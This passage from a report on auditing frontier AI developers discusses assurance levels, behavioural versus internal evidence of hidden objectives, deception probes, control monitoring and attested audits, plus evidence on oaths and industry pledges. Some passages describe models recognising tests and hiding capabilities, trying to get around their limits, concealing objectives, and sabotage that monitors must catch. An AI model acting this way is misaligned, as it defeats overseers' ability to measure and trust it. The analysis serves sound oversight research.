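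Even this limit applies only to attempts of the same kind, not to a more skilled attacker, a better prompt or a version of the model that someone has trained further. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately perform badly. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and might be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

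Tests can also disprove a claim that a behaviour is absent, even when they give evidence that a model has improved. In a test of whether models respected the boundaries of their assigned work, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85 percent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic said that every attempt was of low severity and that the model reported each one itself. An auditor would also want the underlying counts, because 85 percent less could mean 15 attempts instead of 100, or 150 instead of 1,000.

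Outside tests of whether a model lacks a capability often have modest aims. The Opus 5.5 card states that the model is far from being able to replace Anthropic's researchers, and that the company's measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026), the outside tester, had API access to the model for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR said its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic's phrase "consistent with" is therefore fair, but a reader might mistake it for confirmation.

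More access helps auditors but doesn't remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more of the company's internal information. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

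### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

METR's work on Opus 5.5 in September and its work on Anthropic in October could both be called audits in everyday speech, though METR had very different amounts of access in each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such audits apart. Accountants' two levels, limited and reasonable assurance, describe how sure the practitioner is. The AALs also take into account how much the practitioner had to rely on the company's word and how much of the company they examined.

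| Level | Access and scope | Confidence | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Findings hold if the company's information is right | The best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a broader look at risks across the company | Less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
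| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions that the auditor has to take for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | The auditor can rule out deception that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit of Larkmoor might involve testing L4 and reading the company's summary of its biological evaluations. At AAL-2, the auditor would probably interview the staff and read the original records, so she would have a good chance of learning about the abandoned trial. She might still miss it if Larkmoor had forged those records and coached its staff. PIP, the breast-implant maker, deceived its certifier in much the same way, and only AAL-4 is meant to rule out such deception.

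Depending on the level and the subject, access could include a model's internal workings, its training process, the company's use of computing power and the records of its decisions. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. The access rules in the Illinois law might support an AAL-2 audit, but Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria. An auditor who can only check the company's work against the company's own thresholds may fail the neutrality test in ISAE 3000, even with plenty of access.

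They also argue that findings need explicit conditions for validity, because an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The model might change, or the software around it, or the way people use it. Audit findings should lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For L4, a finding might read:

> This finding is valid until 30 November 2026. It lapses earlier if Larkmoor changes L4's weights or filters, gives L4 access to new tools, or learns of a technique that gets past the biological filter in more than 1 percent of attempts.

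Anthropic's own judgements show why the date matters. In its 24 July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic described an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". By its 1 September card, after disclosures of incidents involving its models, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". A three-year certificate that repeated the July wording would have been out of date in less than six weeks. The jailbreak claim about Opus 5.5 could also become outdated. Anthropic has given the model a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it works to reduce false alarms, so an auditor's finding about the filters should lapse when that margin narrows.

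A fixed expiry date isn't enough, because a serious change could happen the day after the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents. They suggest automated checks for things that change quickly, such as the settings of a model that customers are using.

### Can tests of behaviour verify what regulators ask for?

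An AAL-4 audit could rule out deception by the company but not necessarily by the model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that current methods are unable to exclude the second kind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
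2. Developers mostly supply behavioural evidence, which means records of what the model did when someone tested it.
3. A model that conceals an objective during tests produces the same record as a model that never had one.
4. Evidence from inside the model might tell the two apart, but outside assessors rarely get the access they would need, and the methods are still immature.
5. Behavioural evidence therefore cannot support these claims, however well the testers do their work.

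They call the result "fragile assurance". A claim is fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the claim goes further than the evidence supports. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as that a model has a certain capability or that its bias stays within a limit.

The weakest part of Seth and Sankarapu's argument is their account of what governments ask for. They list 21 laws, policies and other instruments, but checked only four against the original legal texts. They also judged what kind of evidence each one implicitly assumes, which is different from what it legally requires. California's SB 53, for example, doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objective. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, but SB 53 has civil penalties of its own. The argument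 still matters because developers make claims about misalignment whether or not the law requires them, and readers may give these claims more weight than the evidence justifies.

The point about concealment is correct if a model hides its objective perfectly, but in practice the value of a clean result depends on how often the tests would catch a model with a hidden objective. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that L4 has one. If a model with a hidden objective would pass the tests 95 percent of the time, a clean result should lower her estimate only to about 9.5 percent. If the tests would catch half of such models, her estimate should fall to about 5 percent. Behavioural evidence can therefore be informative, but she needs to know the detection rate. Testers can estimate it by training models to have hidden objectives and counting how many they catch. That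 estimate is useful only if the planted objectives resemble ones that might arise by accident.

The argument is less persuasive for limits on dangerous capabilities. A model might hide a skill, but testers can use rewards, better tools and further training to draw it out. They can't be certain they have succeeded, but these methods make concealment harder, so the problem is closer to the ordinary difficulty of proving that a skill is absent than to the search for a hidden objective.

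Seth and Sankarapu recommend three kinds of evidence from inside a model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies deception. Activation patching alters part of that activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Comparing the model before and after safety training may show when the pattern appeared. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones.

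Those figures are impressive, but the probe would be hard to use in an audit of a model that rarely deceives anyone. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, it would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so over 99 percent of its alarms would be false. Good results on known examples would also be weak evidence that the probe could detect a kind of deception its designers had never seen.

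In another experiment, teams with interpretability tools, which are used to study a model's internal workings, were better at finding a planted objective than a team without access to the data. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it is hard to say how much the tools themselves helped because the other team lacked the data.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could be just as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more scientific. They reply that agreement between three different methods is more convincing than any one result. They propose a pilot in which a verifier sets the minimum scores in advance, repeats the developer's analyses and publishes the results even if the analyses fail. But the pilot covers only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, such as "the model refuses detailed help with making a biological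 weapon". It would therefore start with a claim that behavioural tests can already partly check, and leave out the general claim that a model has no hidden objective. The methods are also currently feasible only for models much smaller than the largest ones.

Larkmoor could instead assume that L4 might have a hidden objective, and claim that its monitoring would stop the model from doing serious damage. An auditor could plant attempts at sabotage and count how many the monitors caught. Seth and Sankarapu accept that this approach is useful but say that it answers a different question, because it depends on the controls continuing to work. They are right, but an auditor can test the controls today, so a claim about them may be worth more to the public than one about the model's objectives.

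Seth and Sankarapu argue persuasively that passing ordinary tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. But their title goes too far if it suggests that such tests provide no evidence, or that every law they list requires proof of this kind.

### Proving which test ran on which model

An auditor may also doubt that the reported test took place, or that customers are using the model that passed it. Machine attestation can help with both. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would let an auditor test L4 without seeing its weights or showing Larkmoor the test questions.

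The system uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed and encrypted area inside a computer. Even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter what happens there. It also uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of digital files. Changing one character in a file produces a different hash. An audit of L4 would go like this:

1. The auditor agrees with a regulator on the test questions and the software that will run and score them.
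2. The sealed environment starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that identifies the software and the key.
3. Larkmoor and the auditor check this signature. Each then encrypts its own files so that only the sealed environment can open them, and Larkmoor sends the model while the auditor sends the test.
4. The environment calculates the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring software. It runs the test and produces a single overall score.
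5. The chip signs a record that ties the score to those hashes, and the environment publishes the record in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses L4 in a sealed environment, the environment compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. The customer receives a signed record with each answer, which links the answer to the model and its score.

If Larkmoor secretly replaced L4 with a cheaper version, the hashes would no longer match. If an employee typed the wrong score into the system card, anyone could find the error by checking the log. For automated tests, the hashes and log are stronger evidence than an officer's signature because they don't depend on anyone at Larkmoor being honest or careful.

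Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Amazon's cloud service. They ran 500 prompts from each of three existing benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on ordinary processors with the same number of cores, and 12 cents on a graphics chip, which was also about 100 times faster. They expect newer graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the extra cost to as little as a factor of five. When they wrote, however, this protection did not extend across several chips, and the largest models need many.

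They also had to compress the model to fit it into the sealed environment. The compressed version answered 51.4 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip, though compression was not the only difference between the two runs. The system can prove that Larkmoor made the compressed version from L4 but not that the two behave alike, so a score for one only approximates a score for the other.

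Users have to trust the company that made the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Running the test on several companies' hardware would make users less dependent on any one company. But it would also increase the risk of a leak, because breaking into any of the systems could expose the model or the questions.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the test was any good. If the auditor supplied ten easy questions about school biology, the chip would sign L4's score just as it would sign the result of a rigorous evaluation. The signature wouldn't reveal that the questions had nothing to do with weapons, that L4 had recognised the test and hidden its abilities, or that Larkmoor had tried twenty other tests elsewhere and steered the auditor towards the one with the most flattering result. Some of the most informative evaluations can't take place inside a computer. In Larkmoor's trial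 with virologists, someone would still have to check who the volunteers were, what they did in the laboratory and whether they were trying hard enough.

Machine attestation therefore suits the narrow part of an audit that checks claims about a file and a score. The table lists the evidence and form of assurance that suit each class of claim.

| Type of claim | Evidence an auditor would need | Suitable form of assurance |
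|---|---|---|
| Records of what the company did | Original records, change logs and interviews, including evidence of abandoned work | A signed attestation from a responsible officer, and an audit with reasonable assurance |
| Reported test results | Transcripts, scoring rules, exact model versions and a list of every run | An audit with reasonable assurance; machine attestation for automated tests |
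| Effectiveness of safeguards | Attacks by outsiders, reports of past failures and the current settings | A dated report or certificate for a stated set of attacks, which lapses when the safeguards change |
| Absence of a capability | Tests on the model without its filters, by experts with stated time, tools and access | A report on what the experts tried and failed to make the model do, with an expiry date |
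| Judgement that a risk is acceptable | The developer's full argument, its evidence and any internal disagreement | An independent published review of whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Forecast | The assumptions behind it and the record of earlier forecasts | Limited assurance on the assumptions, and a pledge to take stated action if they prove wrong |
| Values | None that could settle the matter | A pledge, with separate checks on any specific promises in it |

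## Do oaths, certificates and pledges change behaviour?

The evidence is strongest for outside checks. In a field experiment in India, auditors reported more truthfully and factories polluted less once the factories no longer chose and paid their own auditors. Oaths have had modest effects in online experiments, and a large chemical-industry pledge without penalties seems to have had no effect. Hardly any of this research concerns AI companies, and results from hundreds of factories or thousands of volunteers may not hold for a handful of very large developers.

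### Signing first, and swearing at all

In 2012 five researchers reported in PNAS that people lie less if they sign a statement of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. They reasoned that signing first would remind people of their own standards before they had a chance to cheat. One of their experiments used odometer readings that customers had sent to a car insurer. The customers had a reason to understate their mileage, since people who drive less usually pay lower premiums. Collins recounts in *A default of disbelief* that those who signed first reported driving about 2,428 more miles per car, a difference of 10.25 percent. Several government agencies started putting the signature at the top.

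Eight years later the same five researchers and two new colleagues reported in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) that they could not reproduce the result. They ran five experiments on variations of the idea, with 4,559 participants, and then repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people, using methods fixed in advance. Signing first made no difference. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different mileages before the experiment began, which should not happen if the insurer had assigned them at random. In August 2021 the researchers behind the blog Data Colada found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and PNAS retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

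The failed replication concerns only where people sign. It doesn't show that a threat of prosecution fails to deter lying, because nobody in the laboratory faced one. But a regulator shouldn't expect a signature on the first page to make Larkmoor's officer more honest.

The largest test of whether oaths help at all had more encouraging results. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which they could make real money by evading tax. Participants took either no oath or one of 21 oaths that 44 expert researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected. Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points.

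It is much less clear why those ten worked. The researchers found only limited evidence that any factor made the oaths more or less effective. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would do best, though Zickfeld and colleagues report that the experts came closer. Organisations already use oaths without knowing what makes them work. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* gives the MBA Oath and the Dutch Banker's Oath as examples of oaths in use. A legislator drafting an oath for AI developers would do better to test several wordings than to rely on a lawyer's instinct.

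Unlike Larkmoor's officer, the players in the tax game also acted alone, for small sums, and faced no punishment for lying. She would be signing a text that lawyers had drafted about other people's work, with the company's revenue at stake, and could go to prison if she lied. The threat of prison could make her oath more effective than theirs, but pressure from her colleagues could weaken it, and the company could always ask someone more compliant to sign.

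The number of signers matters too. If an oath persuaded even 5 percent more taxpayers to be honest, a tax authority with millions of taxpayers would collect much more money. With six or seven AI developers, an effect of that size might not change a single statement in a given year, and nobody could measure it.

### Chief executives who sign for their accounts

The certifications that chief executives and finance chiefs sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act are a closer comparison, since those officers also vouch for the work of a large organisation. However, it is hard to tell what effect the certifications had.

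Some studies looked at how investors reacted to oaths. In June 2002, a month before the act became law, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the top officers of more than 900 of the largest listed companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate. If investors learned something from these oaths, share prices should have moved when officers swore them or failed to. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no clear reaction. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) covered only 42 banking companies and found that, when officers swore before the deadline, their company's shares rose that day. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge, which might explain the difference. If so, the public could learn more from an oath about an AI developer,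 which is also hard to judge from outside, than from one about a supermarket chain. But both studies measured only what investors believed, so they don't show whether the oaths made the accounts more accurate.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined the accounts themselves in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. They found that managers increasingly used accounting judgements to inflate a year's profits until 2002, for instance by being optimistic about which customers would pay, and did so less afterwards. However, managers increasingly boosted profits by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These changes can hurt the company, but an officer who makes them can truthfully certify the accounts.

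If an AI developer's officers had to swear to its test results, the company might stop exaggerating the results and choose easier tests instead.

Even the decline in misleading accounting is weak evidence that signatures change behaviour. The same act created a new regulator for auditors, required auditors to examine large companies' internal controls and protected whistleblowers. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in the same year, which must have frightened the remaining auditors. Because all listed companies had to start signing at about the same time, researchers had no group of similar companies that had the other reforms but not the signature. A law that put every large AI developer under oath on the same day would recreate this problem. Introducing the oath in stages would hardly help, since comparing three developers with three others would prove very little.

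### The Gujarat experiment

The evidence on outside checks is much better because researchers could randomly assign companies to different systems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory normally hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times to measure pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on about half of 473 factories for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

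| | Usual system | Experimental system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The factory | A central pool |
| How much? | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; between 35,000 and 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who checked the auditor's readings? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 percent of the measurements without warning |

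The usual price of an audit was 24,000 rupees, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably inventing their readings.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges'. An auditor who wants to protect a client without attracting attention would report readings just under the limit.

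Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The experimental system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories in the experiment than at their other clients, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the experiment.

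The factories changed their behaviour too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the experiment than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to be statistically significant. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from a truthful report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Many of these factories were still over the legal limits afterwards, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. A few extreme readings under the usual system make the effect look larger. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they argue that the extreme readings were genuine.

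The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, since the factories got all of them together, but there are some hints. Auditors' reported pollution levels jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at factories under the usual system, where they had previously had no reason to expect a check.

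### Would it work for AI auditors?

Auditors of AI developers face the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. Larkmoor's auditor would depend on Larkmoor for next year's fee, so the experiment supports the proposals to assign auditors or pay them from a pool. But three features of the experiment would be hard to reproduce in AI.

- **A measurement that someone else can repeat.** The colleges could take a second sample from the same chimney. A second team could rerun L4's automated tests in much the same way, but it couldn't check a judgement that the remaining risk is "low" by measuring it again.
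- **A regulator that punishes bad results.** Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. If an AI regulator can't act on a bad report, a more truthful auditor might not change what the developer does.
- **Plenty of auditors and clients.** The experiment began with 42 audit firms, and the accuracy bonus depended on ranking them against each other. If only three firms could audit a frontier model, random assignment would keep sending the same people back to the same companies, and a ranking would mean little.

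Having few frontier developers to audit also has an advantage, because a government could pay a second team to repeat part of every audit. The researchers in the experiment could afford to check only a fifth of the readings.

### Who applies for a certificate?

A certificate can mislead even if every holder meets its requirements, because of who chooses to apply. Economists call this adverse selection. It occurs when people know something about themselves that others can't see, and those with the most to hide are the keenest to take up an offer. For example, someone who expects to live to 100 has more reason than most to buy an annuity, which pays an income for life, so an insurer that ignores this will lose money. Similarly, an untrustworthy company may be the one that most needs a certificate to make it look trustworthy, and it will get one if it can do so easily.

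Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this effect among websites. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier at the time, sold a privacy seal that sites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of members with SiteAdvisor's safety ratings for about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites, gave them email addresses and installed their programs to see whether spam or spyware followed. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

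Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 percent of the sites without one. The difference remained after adjustment for the sites' popularity, and also among only the sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to be judged untrustworthy.

The result also follows from a simple rule of probability. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it:

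P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, untrustworthy sites were more likely to have the seal than trustworthy ones. About 0.38 percent of untrustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites. Most sites with the seal were still safe, but a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

If all visitors had known this, the seal would have been worthless and sites would have stopped paying up to $7,999 a year for it. Edelman suggests some visitors were naive and others were slow to learn. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later applicants could benefit from the reputation those members had given the seal. By his estimate, none of the 28 sites with a seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4 percent of the 1,554 sites with one in January 2006 were. He had no record of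 how the sites had behaved in earlier years, so he assumed their conduct hadn't changed.

TRUSTe also rarely punished its members. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards without concluding that any required a member to change its practices.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, arguing that its own processes were rigorous because 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and every certified site had to change something first. This could be true without contradicting Edelman, since the seal might have made each applicant a little better and still have attracted applicants who were worse than average. His study compares sites with and without a seal, not the same sites before and after certification, so it shows what a visitor could infer from the seal but not whether earning it changed a site's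 conduct. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy seal didn't restrict.

BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, did better. It assessed applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Of its 287 certified sites in the data, only three (about 1 percent) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. The programme had a backlog and later stopped taking new applicants, so Edelman doubted that strict checks could work for a large part of the web.

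That doubt matters less for AI, where a certifier might have six important clients instead of thousands. Adverse selection would also look different, because most of the large AI companies already have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so having one does little to separate careful companies from careless ones. A careless developer could still choose a lenient certifier or leave its riskiest work out of the certificate's scope. A compulsory audit, such as the one in Illinois from 2028, removes the choice of whether to apply, but the developer can still choose its auditor.

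### What happened when chemical companies made a pledge

The share of the public that viewed the American chemical industry favourably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, a reputation problem that AI companies might recognise. The disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, had damaged every chemical company's reputation, because most people didn't distinguish one from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

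*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether the programme worked. The programme's codes covered more than 100 management practices, such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but set no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association with the chief executive's signature. No outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had about 180 members and had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

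King and Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of chemical companies outside the association. They found no sign that the programme had made its members improve faster, and some evidence that members were improving more slowly than the other companies. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members. Executives might have been spurred to improve by shame at reporting poor progress to their peers, or learned better methods at the association's many workshops, but King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

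The whole industry was getting cleaner during this period, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A report that covered only members would therefore have shown falling emissions and made the pledge look successful. AI developers' safety practices may also improve for reasons unrelated to their pledges, such as new laws or customer demands. Without a comparison to companies that made no pledge, it would be easy to credit the pledges for that improvement.

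The study has its own limits. Companies chose whether to join the programme, so members and non-members may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Emissions were also only one of the programme's concerns, which included worker safety and the transport of chemicals.

By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that they need clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties.

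*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses three obstacles to such programmes, which apply unequally to AI. Free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it, should be less of a problem among six companies than among 180, because each has more to lose from a scandal and can watch the others more easily. Adverse selection should also matter less when nearly all the leading companies have signed. But moral hazard, which here means signing up and then not making the effort, doesn't depend on how many companies take part. The White House Accord, like Responsible Care, lets each company decide what its controls should achieve. It differs in promising an external auditor, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that this auditor's independence will matter a great deal.

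### How AI companies scored on their 2023 promises

Only one of these studies measures AI companies directly. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects from security to watermarks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. They looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

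The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | What affected it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other proof of a file's origin | 92% | Companies that made no audio or images passed automatically |
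| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company scored for helping citizens to understand the technology |
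| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the risks listed in the commitment |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The average score for protecting model weights is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. The introduction gives the company zero and reports an average of 17 percent, but the table gives it full marks. Protecting weights has the lowest average in either case.

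A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it protects its weights. Some of the commitments were too vague to score with much confidence. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

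The high scores are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, but it might have done most of those things without making any promise. The researchers had no scores from before July 2023 and no similar companies that had refused to sign, so they could measure whether companies' public conduct matched the commitments but not whether the commitments changed it. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, partly to show what they are doing differently.

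The scores still offer some guidance about the White House Accord, since five of its six signatories had also made the 2023 commitments. Those five scored from 50 percent (Nvidia) to 83 percent (OpenAI). The sixth, xAI, hadn't signed in 2023.

The promise that companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because a framework is either public or not. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so 60 percent of the twenty companies that made the promise had published one about a year and a half after the summit. Three of the twelve frameworks had no capability thresholds, although the companies had promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. A higher count in 2026 or later would be weaker evidence of the pledge's effect, because since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework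 whether or not they made the pledge.

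## What does a false safety claim cost?

False safety claims have cost companies little so far. Regulators have accused several companies of making false or unsupported claims about AI products, and most of those companies had to change their advertising but paid no fine. The largest fines in the newer AI laws could make lying unprofitable for a frontier developer if someone has a reasonable chance of discovering the lie. False claims can also lead to investor lawsuits, cancelled contracts or prison, though each applies only to some kinds of statement.

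### Five cases about AI products

Even before SB 53, American regulators could act against false claims about AI under general consumer protection and securities laws. The best-known cases concern much simpler products than frontier models. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the model behind the tool to classify only academic writing. In independent tests on general text, the tool was 53 percent accurate, not much better than a coin toss. The FTC's final order bars Workado from claiming that such a product works unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The company must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

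IntelliVision said that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. It also alleged that IntelliVision falsely claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces and couldn't adequately support its claim that a photo or video would never fool the system. IntelliVision paid nothing, but the order restricting what it can say about its technology lasts 20 years, as Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* notes.

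Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools and other customers. The FTC alleged that it had made false claims about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. The settlement banned unsupported claims and let some schools cancel contracts that usually ran for several years. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but objected to the cancellations. Cancellations could hurt a company that depends on long subscriptions more than a modest fine would.

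None of these three settlements included a fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deceptive claim under section 5 of the FTC Act. Once a company is under an order, each violation of the order can cost it more than $50,000.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can fine first offenders. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had told clients they used AI in ways they did not. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Two More “AI Washing” Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024).

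Texas's case against Pieces Technologies comes closest to involving a safety claim about a language model. Pieces sold software that summarised patients' records to at least four Texas hospitals, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general's office said its investigation had found such figures "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied this and paid nothing. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, it did accept stricter rules for its future marketing, including explaining what any accuracy figure it advertises means and how it calculated the figure.

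Anyone with a few hundred texts of known origin could have tested Workado's detector. Larkmoor's claim about biological weapons is much harder to check from outside, because a member of the public would have to ask a model for help with a weapon.

### Evidence before the claim

The Workado order applies a general rule of American advertising law, under which a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), one ground for the complaint was that Workado lacked support for its accuracy figure when it published the claim. The FTC set out the rule in 1972, in a case about Pfizer's advertisements for a sunburn treatment. How much evidence a company needs depends on the product and the claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable.

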